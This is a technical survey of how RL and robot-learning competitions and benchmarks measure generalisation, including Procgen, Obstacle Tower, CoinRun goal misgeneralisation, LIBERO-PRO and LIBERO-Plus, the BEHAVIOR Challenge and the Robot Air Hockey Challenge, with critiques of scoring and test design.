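TRI, a team from the Toyota Research Institute, won both tracks. Schapke came second with unlimited training levels but eighth with 200. The last column is a rough estimate of how much each entry lost by training on only 200 levels. It is rough because teams could submit different code for each track. Both scores come from test levels, so the difference is not the generalisation gap.

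The final score in each track was the best of three runs. This favours methods with erratic results, since the best of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging the runs would better show how a method usually performs.

MSRL's generalisation score was more than two and a half times the baseline's, which shows how much ordinary tuning can achieve. The team kept the baseline's algorithm but adjusted its settings and network size, and added a penalty on large network weights. Almost all the finalists tuned their settings, and the private games were the main check on whether such tuning would carry over.

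The private games were an imperfect check. In the blog post *NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition*, a member of the winning team recalls that the leaderboard revealed information about performance on them. In a few cases, the private and public games favored different settings, and the team chose the ones that worked best on the private games. The writer believed that the four private games made up half the final score, but Mohanty and colleagues give a formula that weights all 20 games equally.

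The same post reports that the team rose from seventh on the leaderboard to first in the final. The writer suspects that some teams had overfitted to the leaderboard, which, according to the post, ranked entries on six public games. That is plausible because the final added ten public games, but the extra games and a best-of-three rule could have changed the order even without overfitting. The post and the official table also differ on the team's place in the generalisation track, which is second in the post and first in the table.

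### Obstacle Tower and its hidden seeds

In 2019, Unity held a competition that gave entrants 100 public towers and tested their agents on others. Juliani and colleagues had already compared agents on a single fixed tower, on five new towers, and on new towers with an unfamiliar visual theme. They trained some agents on one tower and others on 100, using two standard algorithms, PPO and Rainbow. They also tested 15 Unity employees, who had five minutes to practise. The table gives the average number of floors completed.

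| | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers and theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one training tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, 100 training towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, one training tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, 100 training towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

The Rainbow agent trained on a single tower did better on the fixed tower, but the one trained on 100 towers was clearly better on new towers. Juliani and colleagues think the single-tower agent had probably memorised the way to the keys and locked doors. All four agents did badly with the new theme. People's scores dropped too, although the sample was small.

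*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winner of the competition reached floor 19.4 on average and the runner-up floor 16. Both agents generalised well enough to beat the human average of around floor 15. Other teams found that their agents did much worse on the hidden towers than in their own tests.

In a thread on the competition's forum called *Different results between training, debug and evaluation*, one team reported that its agent averaged above 20 on the training seeds. The agent got past floor 5 on those seeds 99% of the time, but it always stopped there in the first evaluation episode. The team tried a different model for that floor and got the same result. Another participant suggested that the agent had overfitted to the 100 public seeds, and described a similar experience in which further training had not made the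 evaluation results more reliable. The first team came to agree, though it had not expected overfitting in such a complex environment.

This is the team's own diagnosis, and the team did not give its average score on the hidden towers. A software fault seems less likely, because the agent performed as expected in the competition's debug mode. The single blocked episode could be bad luck, because an agent that fails on one tower in a hundred would have about a 5% chance of meeting one among five. But the team reported that its scores on the evaluation seeds were very different overall, which is harder to explain by luck.

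Pleines and colleagues, who had finished seventh, measured the effect more carefully after the competition. They trained an agent three times on 100 seeds and three visual themes, and limited the tower to ten floors. It reached an average floor of about 8.7 on the training seeds and about 6 on five new ones. On two new themes, it reached only about floor 1. Testing on hidden seeds alone would therefore have shown a moderate drop in performance but missed the much larger one caused by changing the tower's appearance.

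Five hidden towers are also a small sample, and the agent's results varied widely even when it repeated the same tower.

### New maps in each round

Organisers can also design maps by hand and add them during a competition. *AI-Olympics* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of online contests, held between 2021 and 2023, in which two agents compete at simulated sports. In the Running game, which had 145 participants, the agents race through a maze to a finish line. They can see only part of their surroundings and lose control if they run out of energy. Some walls are sticky and slow an agent that touches them.

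The first round used two maps. Each later round added two more, built from the same elements, and the organisers made the new maps more likely to come up. The organisers report that agents consistently got better at moving around and finishing on newly introduced maps. They attribute this to entrants adding the new maps to their training, and conclude that agents' ability to generalise improved over time.

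Reusing maps makes better scores harder to interpret. A map is unseen only the first time agents run on it. Once entrants can train on it, a better score may mean that an agent has learned to handle more varied mazes, or only that it has learned that map. By the fourth round, the pool would contain eight maps, six of which had already appeared. A team could do well on those six by memorising them, since CoinRun agents overfitted even when trained on thousands of levels.

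The claim may still be partly right, since training on eight maps should prepare an agent better for a ninth than training on two. The organisers could check this by looking only at scores from each map's first round. Higher scores on new maps in later rounds would be evidence of generalisation, provided the later maps were not easier. Running an unchanged first-round agent on every map could help correct for difficulty. Wang and colleagues do not publish scores by map and round, so their paper does not show whether agents generalised better or entrants just caught up with each new pair of maps.

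The organisers could have kept the design and still obtained a clean measurement by publishing two scores in each round. The score on the new maps would have measured performance on unfamiliar layouts, and the score on the old maps would have measured how well entrants had prepared for familiar ones.

### The moved coin

Even a large supply of unseen levels leaves a gap in testing if the generator always puts something important in the same place. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can earn the same reward by looking for the coin or by running right and avoiding obstacles.

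Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, far more than the deeper network had needed to close its generalisation gap. They put the coin at a random reachable spot in each test level. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

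More ordinary levels could not have revealed this, however many the researchers had used. Suppose one policy seeks the coin and another runs right, and both are equally good at avoiding obstacles. Then on every level c that the standard generator can build:

S(π_coin, c) = S(π_right, c).

The two policies have the same expected score and the same generalisation gap. They differ only on levels that the generator never produces.

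Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in the changed environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Both lead to a low score, so an organiser has to look at what the agent does. The researchers propose a formal test that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ, one in which it is pursuing some goal and one in which it is following a fixed rule without a goal:

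p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

If the inequality holds on average while the reward is low, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for a path on which the agent wandered at random after its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers used simpler experiments for CoinRun. In one, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

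An agent that runs to the right will often pick up the coin by accident, so its score can look respectable. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would get the coin by accident, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's lead of less than 4 points could simply come from being better at staying alive. Without the baseline, a reader might take 59% as evidence that the agent usually understood the task.

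Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent could find coins anywhere in the test levels. Entrants may gain more from a small amount of the right kind of variety than from a very large number of ordinary levels.

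The same effect appeared in games without coins. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In a third game, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need before opening the last chest. This test changed the number of objects as well as their positions.

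The intended task determines whether such a failure counts against an agent. In the usual CoinRun levels, the reward fits both getting the coin and reaching the end, so the levels don't show which is the goal. Moving the coin is a fair test of robustness if the organiser has told entrants that the agent must collect it wherever it is. If entrants know only the training levels, the failure may reflect an ambiguous task more than poor learning.

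An organiser can look for this kind of ambiguity by listing the features that stay the same in every training level and changing them one at a time. For the robot that has to cross a room, the door may always be on the far wall and always be the brightest object in view. Testing the robot with a door on a side wall, and separately with a window brighter than the door, would show whether it relies on either feature. Langosco and colleagues varied appearance in this way in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

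### A race on a different circuit

Physical competitions usually have to announce course changes, because teams need to know where they will race. In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), teams write the software for identical driverless cars and race them against each other. On 5 September 2026, the league held its first race outside the United Arab Emirates, at Imola in Italy, after two years at the Yas Marina Circuit in Abu Dhabi. Yas Marina is mostly flat, while Imola has bumps, changes in elevation and narrow racing lines, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-UAE team wins autonomous car race in Italy on third attempt* (2026).

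Team Kinetiz, which had come fourth in the 2025 final, won the 12-lap race by almost 11 seconds. TUM, the Technical University of Munich team that had won in 2024 and 2025, finished last of the five. Its car had a technical problem that the reports do not connect with the new circuit, so the result does not show that TUM's software was too closely fitted to Yas Marina. Unimore Racing led early on, then slowed because of its own technical problem and collided with PoliMOVE. The Straits Times reports that the collision eliminated both cars, while Al Zaabi's *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* lists them third and fourth, ahead of TUM.

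Kinetiz's win is not clear evidence of generalisation either, because the team had refined its software between races. Its leader, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, credited three years of experience rather than a "magic algorithm". To measure how well software transfers between circuits, the organisers would have to run each team's Yas Marina version unchanged at Imola, over many laps. They could then compare each car's lap times with a human driver's on both circuits, to allow for Imola being harder.

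## Changing starting positions

A robot that always starts in the same place can reach a door by replaying a stored sequence of turns. Starting it in another corner reveals this, because the same turns no longer lead to the door. Moving an object is a similar test for a robot arm, because an arm that replays stored movements will reach for the object's old position.

The change has to be large enough. Suppose a replayed grasp still works when the object lies within a distance r of its old place along one axis. The organiser shifts the object by a random amount between −j and j, with every amount equally likely. The replay then succeeds with probability:

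P(success) = min(1, r / j).

If the gripper tolerates an error of 2 cm, the replay never fails with shifts of up to 1 cm but fails four times out of five with shifts of up to 10 cm. Small random shifts (jitter) are therefore a poor test of whether an agent looks at the object. Random starts also often failed to expose memorisation in the 2018 maze experiments.

The difficulty of a test and the meaning of a failure also depend on whether the test positions lie inside the range the agent trained on. An agent that has practised with a cup anywhere in a 10 cm square can often handle a new point in the square by blending movements it already knows. If it fails there, that suggests it memorised individual positions. When the cup is 20 cm outside the square, the agent has to locate it and plan a reach it has never made. Failing to do so counts as poor robustness only if the intended task includes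 those positions.

### A ball in one place

In an early example, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained pairs of agents against each other in four simulated contests, including a penalty shoot-out. The kicker gained 1,000 points for getting the ball past a defender and through the goal, and lost 1,000 if it failed.

When nothing varied between episodes, the kickers overfitted to the one ball position they had practised with. But varying the positions of the ball and both players widely from the beginning stopped them learning to kick at all. An untrained agent has to reach the ball and send it into the goal partly by chance before it can learn from success, and wide variation gives it too much to explore. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a little variation and gradually increased it during training, which they report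 worked well in all four contests. Their evidence for the kicker is mainly a plot of its win rate, which supports gradual widening as a way to learn but doesn't show how far the skill extends beyond the trained range.

### LIBERO-PRO

The same problem has reappeared in much larger models. LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It comes with 50 human demonstrations of each task. Researchers usually report scores on four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (or LIBERO-10), with 50 episodes per task. Most agents tested on it are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many score above 90%.

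Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores largely reflect memorisation. They describe a task by its instruction l, its visual surroundings W, its objects O, their starting arrangement R₀ and its success condition G. For a LIBERO test task, marked with a prime:

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G and R₀′ ≈ R₀.

Only the starting arrangement differs from training, and by so little that a person can hardly see it. LIBERO-PRO changes each part deliberately:

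- Appearance: objects have a different colour, texture or size.
- Position: objects start in different places.
- Wording: the instruction has the same meaning in other words.
- Task: the arm has to handle a different object or perform a different action.
- Surroundings: the background, table or lighting is different.

Zhou and colleagues kept the 50 episodes per task, so each combination of suite and change has 500 episodes. They tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and the newer π0.5. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces the scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The table shows these scores as percentages, averaged over the four suites.

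| Model | Appearance | Position | Wording | Task | Surroundings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 | 52 |
| π0 | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 39 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 | 53 |

OpenVLA and π0 failed in every suite when objects changed places. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes on Goal but 8% on LIBERO-10. Each figure covers only ten rearranged tasks, so π0.5 may have reached 38% by succeeding on about four of them.

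The high scores for appearance and wording are not good evidence of robustness. An arm that repeats a stored movement will put the bottle in the basket whether the bottle is green or red, and whatever the instruction says. In illustrative episodes, Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty spot. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

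Other researchers have largely reproduced the low scores for position changes. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports an average of 27% for π0.5, and between 0% and 13.5% in every suite for three other models. Individual scores are less consistent, however, with π0.5 scoring 53% on Spatial in that paper and 20% on the leaderboard.

The near-zero scores in the task column are much less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's loader takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. An agent run in the usual way would receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal, so it would fail even if it followed that instruction perfectly. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard entries this affected. They cite an independent re-evaluation, posted on the project's issue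 tracker, in which the correct instruction raised π0.5's score from 4% to 26%. Wu and colleagues report an average of 25% for π0.5 on the same kind of change, which makes the higher figure more plausible. The fault doesn't affect the position test, where the goal stays the same.

### Why LIBERO-Plus gives a milder verdict

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark built on the same 40 tasks, appeared at almost the same time. It changes the layout, the arm's starting pose, the camera angle, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background and the image noise. It has 10,030 variants, and evaluators typically run each one once, as *RoboSeed* (2026) does. The table shows the scores for unchanged tasks and for the two changes that concern starting positions.

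| Model | Unchanged | New arm pose | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 76.6% | 86.0% |

Fei and colleagues measured the results in the first three rows. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) took the last row from another paper for *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In that row, π0.5 scores 84.6% over all seven changes, whereas in LIBERO-PRO the same model scores 53% overall and 21% for position. The gap is larger for π0, which scores 70% with a new layout in one benchmark and 0% in the other.

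Part of the explanation is that the two benchmarks define a new layout differently. LIBERO-Plus may add distracting objects, move the target, or both. When Fei and colleagues separated the two changes, extra objects made little difference to π0 and several other models, but moving the target lowered their scores significantly. An arm that replays its movements can still reach a target that has a new object beside it. LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard test swaps the target with another object, so the same movements take the arm to the wrong object.

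Results also depend on how far the target moves. LIBERO-PRO includes a second position test, outside the leaderboard, that shifts the target in the Object suite by fixed amounts. Zhou and colleagues reported the shifts in unexplained units, which Singh and Kanjilal traced to steps of 7 cm. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 14 cm, and π0.5 beyond 28 cm. When Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 themselves, it succeeded in 91% of episodes after a 7 cm shift along one axis, 60% after 14 cm and 11% after 28 cm, so an organiser could describe the same model as robust or brittle by choosing the distance. π0.5 scored 19.5% on this suite when objects were exchanged, which made an exchange about as hard for it as a shift of 21 to 28 cm.

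The benchmarks also change instructions differently. LIBERO-Plus rewrites them without changing the goal, while LIBERO-PRO also sets new goals. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. They also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without an instruction. The two papers agree on this point, although the seven-part LIBERO-Plus average doesn't include the finding.

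The headline 0% for LIBERO-PRO refers to its hardest changes, while the 84.6% for LIBERO-Plus is an average over all of its changes. Averaging explains less of this disagreement than one might expect. For π0.5, the mean of the two position-related scores in LIBERO-Plus is 81.3%, only about 3 points below the overall figure. Averaging hides far more in LIBERO-PRO, where OpenVLA scores 52% overall but solves no episodes in which objects have moved.

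Scores for the same model also vary between laboratories. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, trained π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus's own training set and measured 75.7% overall and 41.7% with a new arm pose, which is 35 points below the figure in the table. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5. Fei and colleagues measured OpenVLA at 76.5% on unchanged tasks, but the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard lists it at 97% with reworded instructions, probably because the two teams tested different versions of the model. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust, even though the sampling error over 10,030 episodes is very small.

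### RageVLA and the graded test

The most direct attempt to solve LIBERO-PRO's position test is RageVLA, which Singh and Kanjilal built at the company Ragento. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and linked each phase to the object involved. They then moved and rotated the objects at random and carried the gripper's movement along with each object:

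new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose.

A pose is a position and orientation. The formula keeps the gripper's pose relative to the object the same wherever the object is. Singh and Kanjilal replayed each new demonstration in the simulator and kept it only if the task succeeded, which left 132,610 for training. They also moved tasks to other tables and rooms and paraphrased the instructions. A separate part of the system estimates where each object is and sends those locations to the part that chooses movements.

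RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. It scored 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO, and a larger version scored 73%. After position changes, RageVLA succeeded in 59% of episodes, compared with 21% for π0.5. Its success rate varied widely between suites, with 94% on Object, about half on Spatial and LIBERO-10, and 36% on Goal, where π0.5 succeeded in 38%.

Singh and Kanjilal also ran both models on the graded test, with 200 episodes for each distance along each of the table's two axes.

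| Shift | RageVLA, x axis | π0.5, x axis | RageVLA, y axis | π0.5, y axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% | 94.0% | 61.0% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 7.0% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the failures at the largest distances were unavoidable. At 35 cm along the x axis, the target started out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the y axis, some test files moved the basket off the table. Without the impossible episodes, RageVLA's scores at 35 cm are 83% and 52%, and π0.5's remain at zero. Unless the organiser checks that the task is still possible at each distance, the curve will partly measure faults in the test.

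The curve covers only the Object suite, where RageVLA did best on the leaderboard's position test, so it probably makes the system look better than a curve covering all the suites would. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA only once and haven't tried it on a physical robot. The π0.5 they tested had been trained only on the original demonstrations, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the benefit of varied data from the benefit of RageVLA's design.

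The paper's best evidence that RageVLA uses object positions comes from another experiment, which gave each detected object the position of a different one but left the camera images alone. In LIBERO's original layouts, where a stored movement would still have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Removing the list of positions altogether lowered success to 69% when objects had changed places but made no difference in the original layouts, so the original test could not have shown that the list was useful.

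### What a public suite still measures

Singh and Kanjilal made it a rule to take no layout, object pair or instruction from LIBERO-PRO. Their generator was not designed to swap two objects, but it could place an object anywhere within reach, so it could still produce layouts with swapped positions. The two leaderboard scores measure different things, because RageVLA was tested mostly on new positions inside a very wide training range, while π0.5 was tested on positions far outside a narrow one.

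The rule prevents a designer from copying the test, but the designer can still learn from a public list of changes which features to vary in training. RageVLA's training data varied positions, surroundings and wording, and the system did much better than π0.5 on the first two. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours and textures, and when the test changed these, RageVLA scored 72% and π0.5 scored 96%. They say they did not derive their training rules from the benchmark, and varying positions is sensible anyway. Even so, the pattern suggests that the score depends heavily on which changes the designers prepared for.

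A high score is still useful to someone whose robot will face those changes, for the same reason that an openly published distribution of environments can be a fair test. It is weaker evidence about how a model will handle changes the designers did not anticipate. LIBERO-PRO could test this for models built before it came out, such as OpenVLA and π0.5. A leaderboard could help readers distinguish these two uses by marking which models came later and which kinds of variation each had in its training data.

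Training a model for a test suite doesn't improve its results on every part of the suite. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on a training set made for LIBERO-Plus. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, this raised the overall score from 69.6% to 79.6%, mostly through better results with new camera angles, but the score for new arm poses fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. Wei and colleagues' own model gained 2.8 points overall but lost 7 on arm poses. The averages alone would suggest that both models had become more robust to new starting positions. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% for new arm poses without that training set, but states that its method does not by itself resolve large rearrangements.

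Another way to handle moved objects is to avoid learned movements. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, a system in which a large language model writes a program for each task, using tools that locate objects and plan motions, and debugs it on practice layouts. They report high success on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes. ASPIRE used its own layouts and also received depth measurements and object outlines, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the learned models. With two of the strongest language models, each task took about an hour and cost $12 to $18.

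### Separate instances in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

An organiser can also keep the kind of change public and hide the particular starting positions. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks such as turning on a radio, does this with what it calls instances. Instances of a task have the same goal but differ in the initial states of the objects and the robot's starting pose. According to the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for the 2025 contest, there were 50 tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 raise the number to 100. Both years divide the instances of each task in the same way:

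| Instances of each task | Use |
|---|---|
| Training instances, with 200 human demonstrations | Public, for training |
| First 10 extra instances | Public, for the scores that teams report |
| Next 10 extra instances | Public, for a team's own check before it submits |
| 10 further instances | Hidden, for testing the top five entries |

A team runs its agent once on each of the first ten instances and reports the result. The score is the share of the task's goal conditions that hold at the end of the episode, averaged over all tasks. After the deadline, the organisers freeze the leaderboard and run the top five entries on the hidden instances. With 100 tasks, each entry runs 1,000 episodes, which keeps the standard error below about 1.6 points if the episodes are independent.

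Teams could abuse the public instances in two ways. They could train on them, which the 2025 rules forbid, though entrants may gather extra data elsewhere. They could also repeat their runs and report the best ones, since the simulator's results can vary between runs. An agent that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 75% of the time if its team kept the better of two runs on each instance. The 2026 rules forbid this, and teams must submit videos of their runs.

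Entrants in 2026 may choose their robot, but the evaluation software puts it in the starting pose set for that instance. Entrants may use the target's position in the simulator for training. During the test, however, the agent receives only images, depth measurements and readings from its own body, so it has to find displaced objects itself. The 2025 contest had a separate track in which agents could request the objects' exact positions.

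The 2025 evaluation software also let teams run their agents on the training instances to check for a generalisation gap.

The hidden instances make the ranking of the finalists more reliable than their selection. An agent tuned to the ten public instances could take fifth place from a more robust one, which would then never be tested on the hidden instances. Running the top 20 entries on fewer hidden instances each would reduce this risk with a similar amount of testing. The rules also don't specify ranges for how far objects and robots move between instances. A good hidden score is therefore evidence that the agent didn't just memorise starting positions, but not that it can handle positions beyond those in the demonstrations.

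## Changing physics, sensing and operating conditions

A robot can see in its first camera image that someone has moved a cup. It gets no such warning of a slippery floor, a weak motor or a sensor that misreports distances, and has to infer the change from how its own movements turn out. Let s be the state of the environment, a the agent's action and o what the agent observes. A simulator computes:

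s′ = f(s, a; ξ) and o = g(s; ξ).

s′ is the next state, and ξ stands for settings such as mass, friction and sensor noise. An organiser can change ξ without changing the layout or the task. An agent can cope by following a policy that works acceptably for many values of ξ. It can also work out the current conditions and adjust. The winning helicopter agent did this in 2008 by trying ten policies in each new wind.

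Such changes often stand in for the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical system it imitates. Practice on real robots is slow and can damage them, so most teams train in a simulator. Most organisers can't run every entry on a real robot, but they can build a second simulator that deliberately differs from the one entrants trained in.

### Air hockey in two simulators

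Liu, Günster and colleagues ran a contest of this kind at the NeurIPS 2023 conference, which they describe in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024). The agent controls an industrial arm with seven joints that holds a mallet at an air hockey table. Fifty times a second, it receives the position and velocity of the puck and of its own joints, and sends back target positions and velocities for the joints.

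Entrants trained their agents in an ideal simulator. The organisers scored them in a modified one, which differed in four ways:

- Model mismatch: the arm responds a little differently to the same command.
- Observation noise: the measurements contain random errors.
- Puck disturbance: the airflow pushes the puck off course.
- Lost tracking: the reported position of the puck freezes, so the puck seems to stand still.

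A team could run its agent in the modified simulator once a day and download the recorded data. The organisers wanted to imitate an engineer's limited access to a real robot.

Some teams used the recordings to reconstruct the hidden conditions. Air-HocKIT found that, from the same starting conditions, the arm's movements could differ by up to 1 cm between the two simulators. This mattered because the mallet had to stay within 2 cm of the table's height. The team searched for the masses, friction, damping and controller settings that best reproduced the recorded movements. It also estimated the noise from the puck's recorded paths, and added noise and lost tracking to its training. RL3_polimi built its own approximation of the noise. The contest therefore tested both how robust the agents were and how well teams could measure an unfamiliar system.

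### Penalties for unsafe play

The qualifying stage had three tasks. In Hit, the agent had to score a goal at sufficient speed against an opponent that moved in a fixed pattern. In Defend, it had to stop an incoming puck and keep it on its own side. In Prepare, it had to move a puck from near the edge of the table to a good position for a shot.

The organisers ran 1,000 episodes of each task and gave penalty points for actions that could damage a real robot or come too late to control it. An agent received 3 points for each episode in which its mallet left the permitted area, 2 for exceeding a joint's position limit, 1 for exceeding a speed limit, and between 0.5 and 2 for computing too slowly. Agents with up to 500 points were classed as "deployable", those with up to 1,500 as "improvable", and the rest as "non-deployable". All deployable agents ranked above all improvable ones, whatever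 their success rates.

The table shows six of the 13 qualifying results, which include two baselines supplied by the organisers. The penalty points are for each agent's worst task.

| Entry | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Score | Penalty points | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 73.8 | 327.5 | Deployable |
| Air-HocKIT | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 66.2 | 341.0 | Deployable |
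| GXU-LIPE | 30.1% | 29.5% | 66.2% | 37.1 | 475.5 | Deployable |
| SpaceR | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 34.4 | 221.0 | Deployable |
| Kalash Jain | 0.0% | 19.5% | 8.3% | 9.5 | 0.0 | Deployable |
| RL3_polimi | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 41.0 | 920.0 | Improvable |

Liu and colleagues describe the score as the mean of the three success rates, but the published figures fit a weighted mean, with 40% for Hit, 40% for Defend and 20% for Prepare.

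RL3_polimi had the third-highest score but came ninth, behind an agent that never scored a goal in Hit. Almost all of its penalty points came from Hit (920) and Prepare (329), where it used hand-written rules with automatically tuned parameters. In Defend, where it used reinforcement learning with a method that keeps the arm within its limits, it received only 1.5. The team reports that small changes in the rules' parameters could greatly increase the number of violations. Rules that stayed just within the limits in the ideal simulator could easily break them in the modified one.

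However, the standard for "deployable" was lenient. An agent whose mallet left the permitted area in 166 of 1,000 episodes would have received 498 points and still qualified, if it broke no other rule.

The penalties had even stranger effects in the tournament, where agents played 15-minute matches. AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its matches and scored 270 goals to 8. SpaceR came second despite scoring 31 goals and conceding 97, ahead of Air-HocKIT, which scored 232 and conceded 40. AJoy finished fourth with 10 goals to 357. In each of its five wins, the opponent scored more goals but exceeded 135 penalty points, the limit above which an agent was classed as non-deployable in a match.

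Air-HocKIT lost several matches in the first round because of a faulty policy. It fixed the fault and lost only to AiRLIHockey in the second. The final table therefore reflects which agents avoided serious violations more than which played the best air hockey. Ranking agents this way may be right for a robot that can break itself, but someone choosing a control method needs to see the goals and the penalties separately.

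### Switching on one change at a time

The combined score in the modified simulator does not show which change caused an agent's failures. To find out, Liu and colleagues ran the submitted agents in six versions of the simulator: the ideal one, the fully modified one, and four that added a single change to the ideal one. This is a one-factor ablation, and the loss from change i is:

Loss_i = S(ideal) − S(ideal + change i).

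Lost tracking and puck disturbances lowered success the most. Hit was the most sensitive task, probably because it involves fast movements and a small error in angle sends the puck wide. Model mismatch made little difference because the controller continually corrects differences between the arm's actual and intended positions, which compensates for slightly wrong masses or friction. Observation noise had a limited effect because most teams filtered their measurements.

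The small effect of noise therefore applies to agents with filters. An agent that used unfiltered measurements might have performed much worse. The results also depend on how strong the organisers made each change, just as the LIBERO-PRO results for moved objects depended on how far the objects were moved.

A few agents did better when the environment was changed. SpaceR and RL3_polimi, for example, improved on some tasks when the airflow disturbed the puck. Liu and colleagues suggest that the disturbance sometimes moved the puck to places where those policies performed better. They attribute smaller improvements by the two leading teams to chance. Even with 1,000 episodes, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two versions could easily be chance.

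Testing changes separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes in the ideal simulator. Lost tracking alone lowers its success rate by 10 percentage points, puck disturbance by 8, noise by 1 and model mismatch by 1. If all four together lower it by 25 points rather than 20, the other 5 come from the combination. The agent may predict the path of an unseen puck correctly when the puck travels in a straight line, and correct for a gust when it can see the puck, but fail when a gust comes while tracking is lost.

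An organiser could measure this by testing all 16 combinations of the four changes. The qualifying evaluation took about 3.5 hours per agent, so testing all 16 would take about 56 hours. A faster option is to start from the fully modified simulator and switch off one change at a time. This would show how much an agent would gain if engineers fixed only the tracking system, for example, which is more useful for a real table, where all the problems occur together.

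### Whether the modified simulator predicts real play

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method "closely predicts" what to expect on the real robot. They tested the top three tournament agents on a physical table with two robot arms, and the agents could play complete games. But every team did considerably worse there than in simulation, and the organisers had to tune parameters by hand and provide intensive engineering help. The real games therefore did not count towards the result.

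The organisers also put a safety layer between each agent and its robot. It checked every action before the arm carried it out, adjusted actions to keep the mallet at the right height, and restarted the arm if the mallet flipped over. The systems that played on the real table therefore differed slightly from those that had competed in simulation, and good play there was partly due to the safety layer.

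The modified simulator left out the delay between the agent's observation and its action. On the real table, collecting the observation, computing the action and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps. A puck moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 cm in that time, so a movement that was safe in simulation could be unsafe on the table.

The claim could mean that the modified simulator predicts how agents will rank or how well they will play. There is a little evidence that it predicts rank. Liu and colleagues report that AiRLIHockey's approach, which plans each movement with a mathematical model, did best both in the tournament and on the real table. But they recorded only two full games, and a random guess would pick the best of three agents a third of the time. If the claim is about how well the agents will play, it conflicts with the organisers' own statement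 that all three did considerably worse on the real table.

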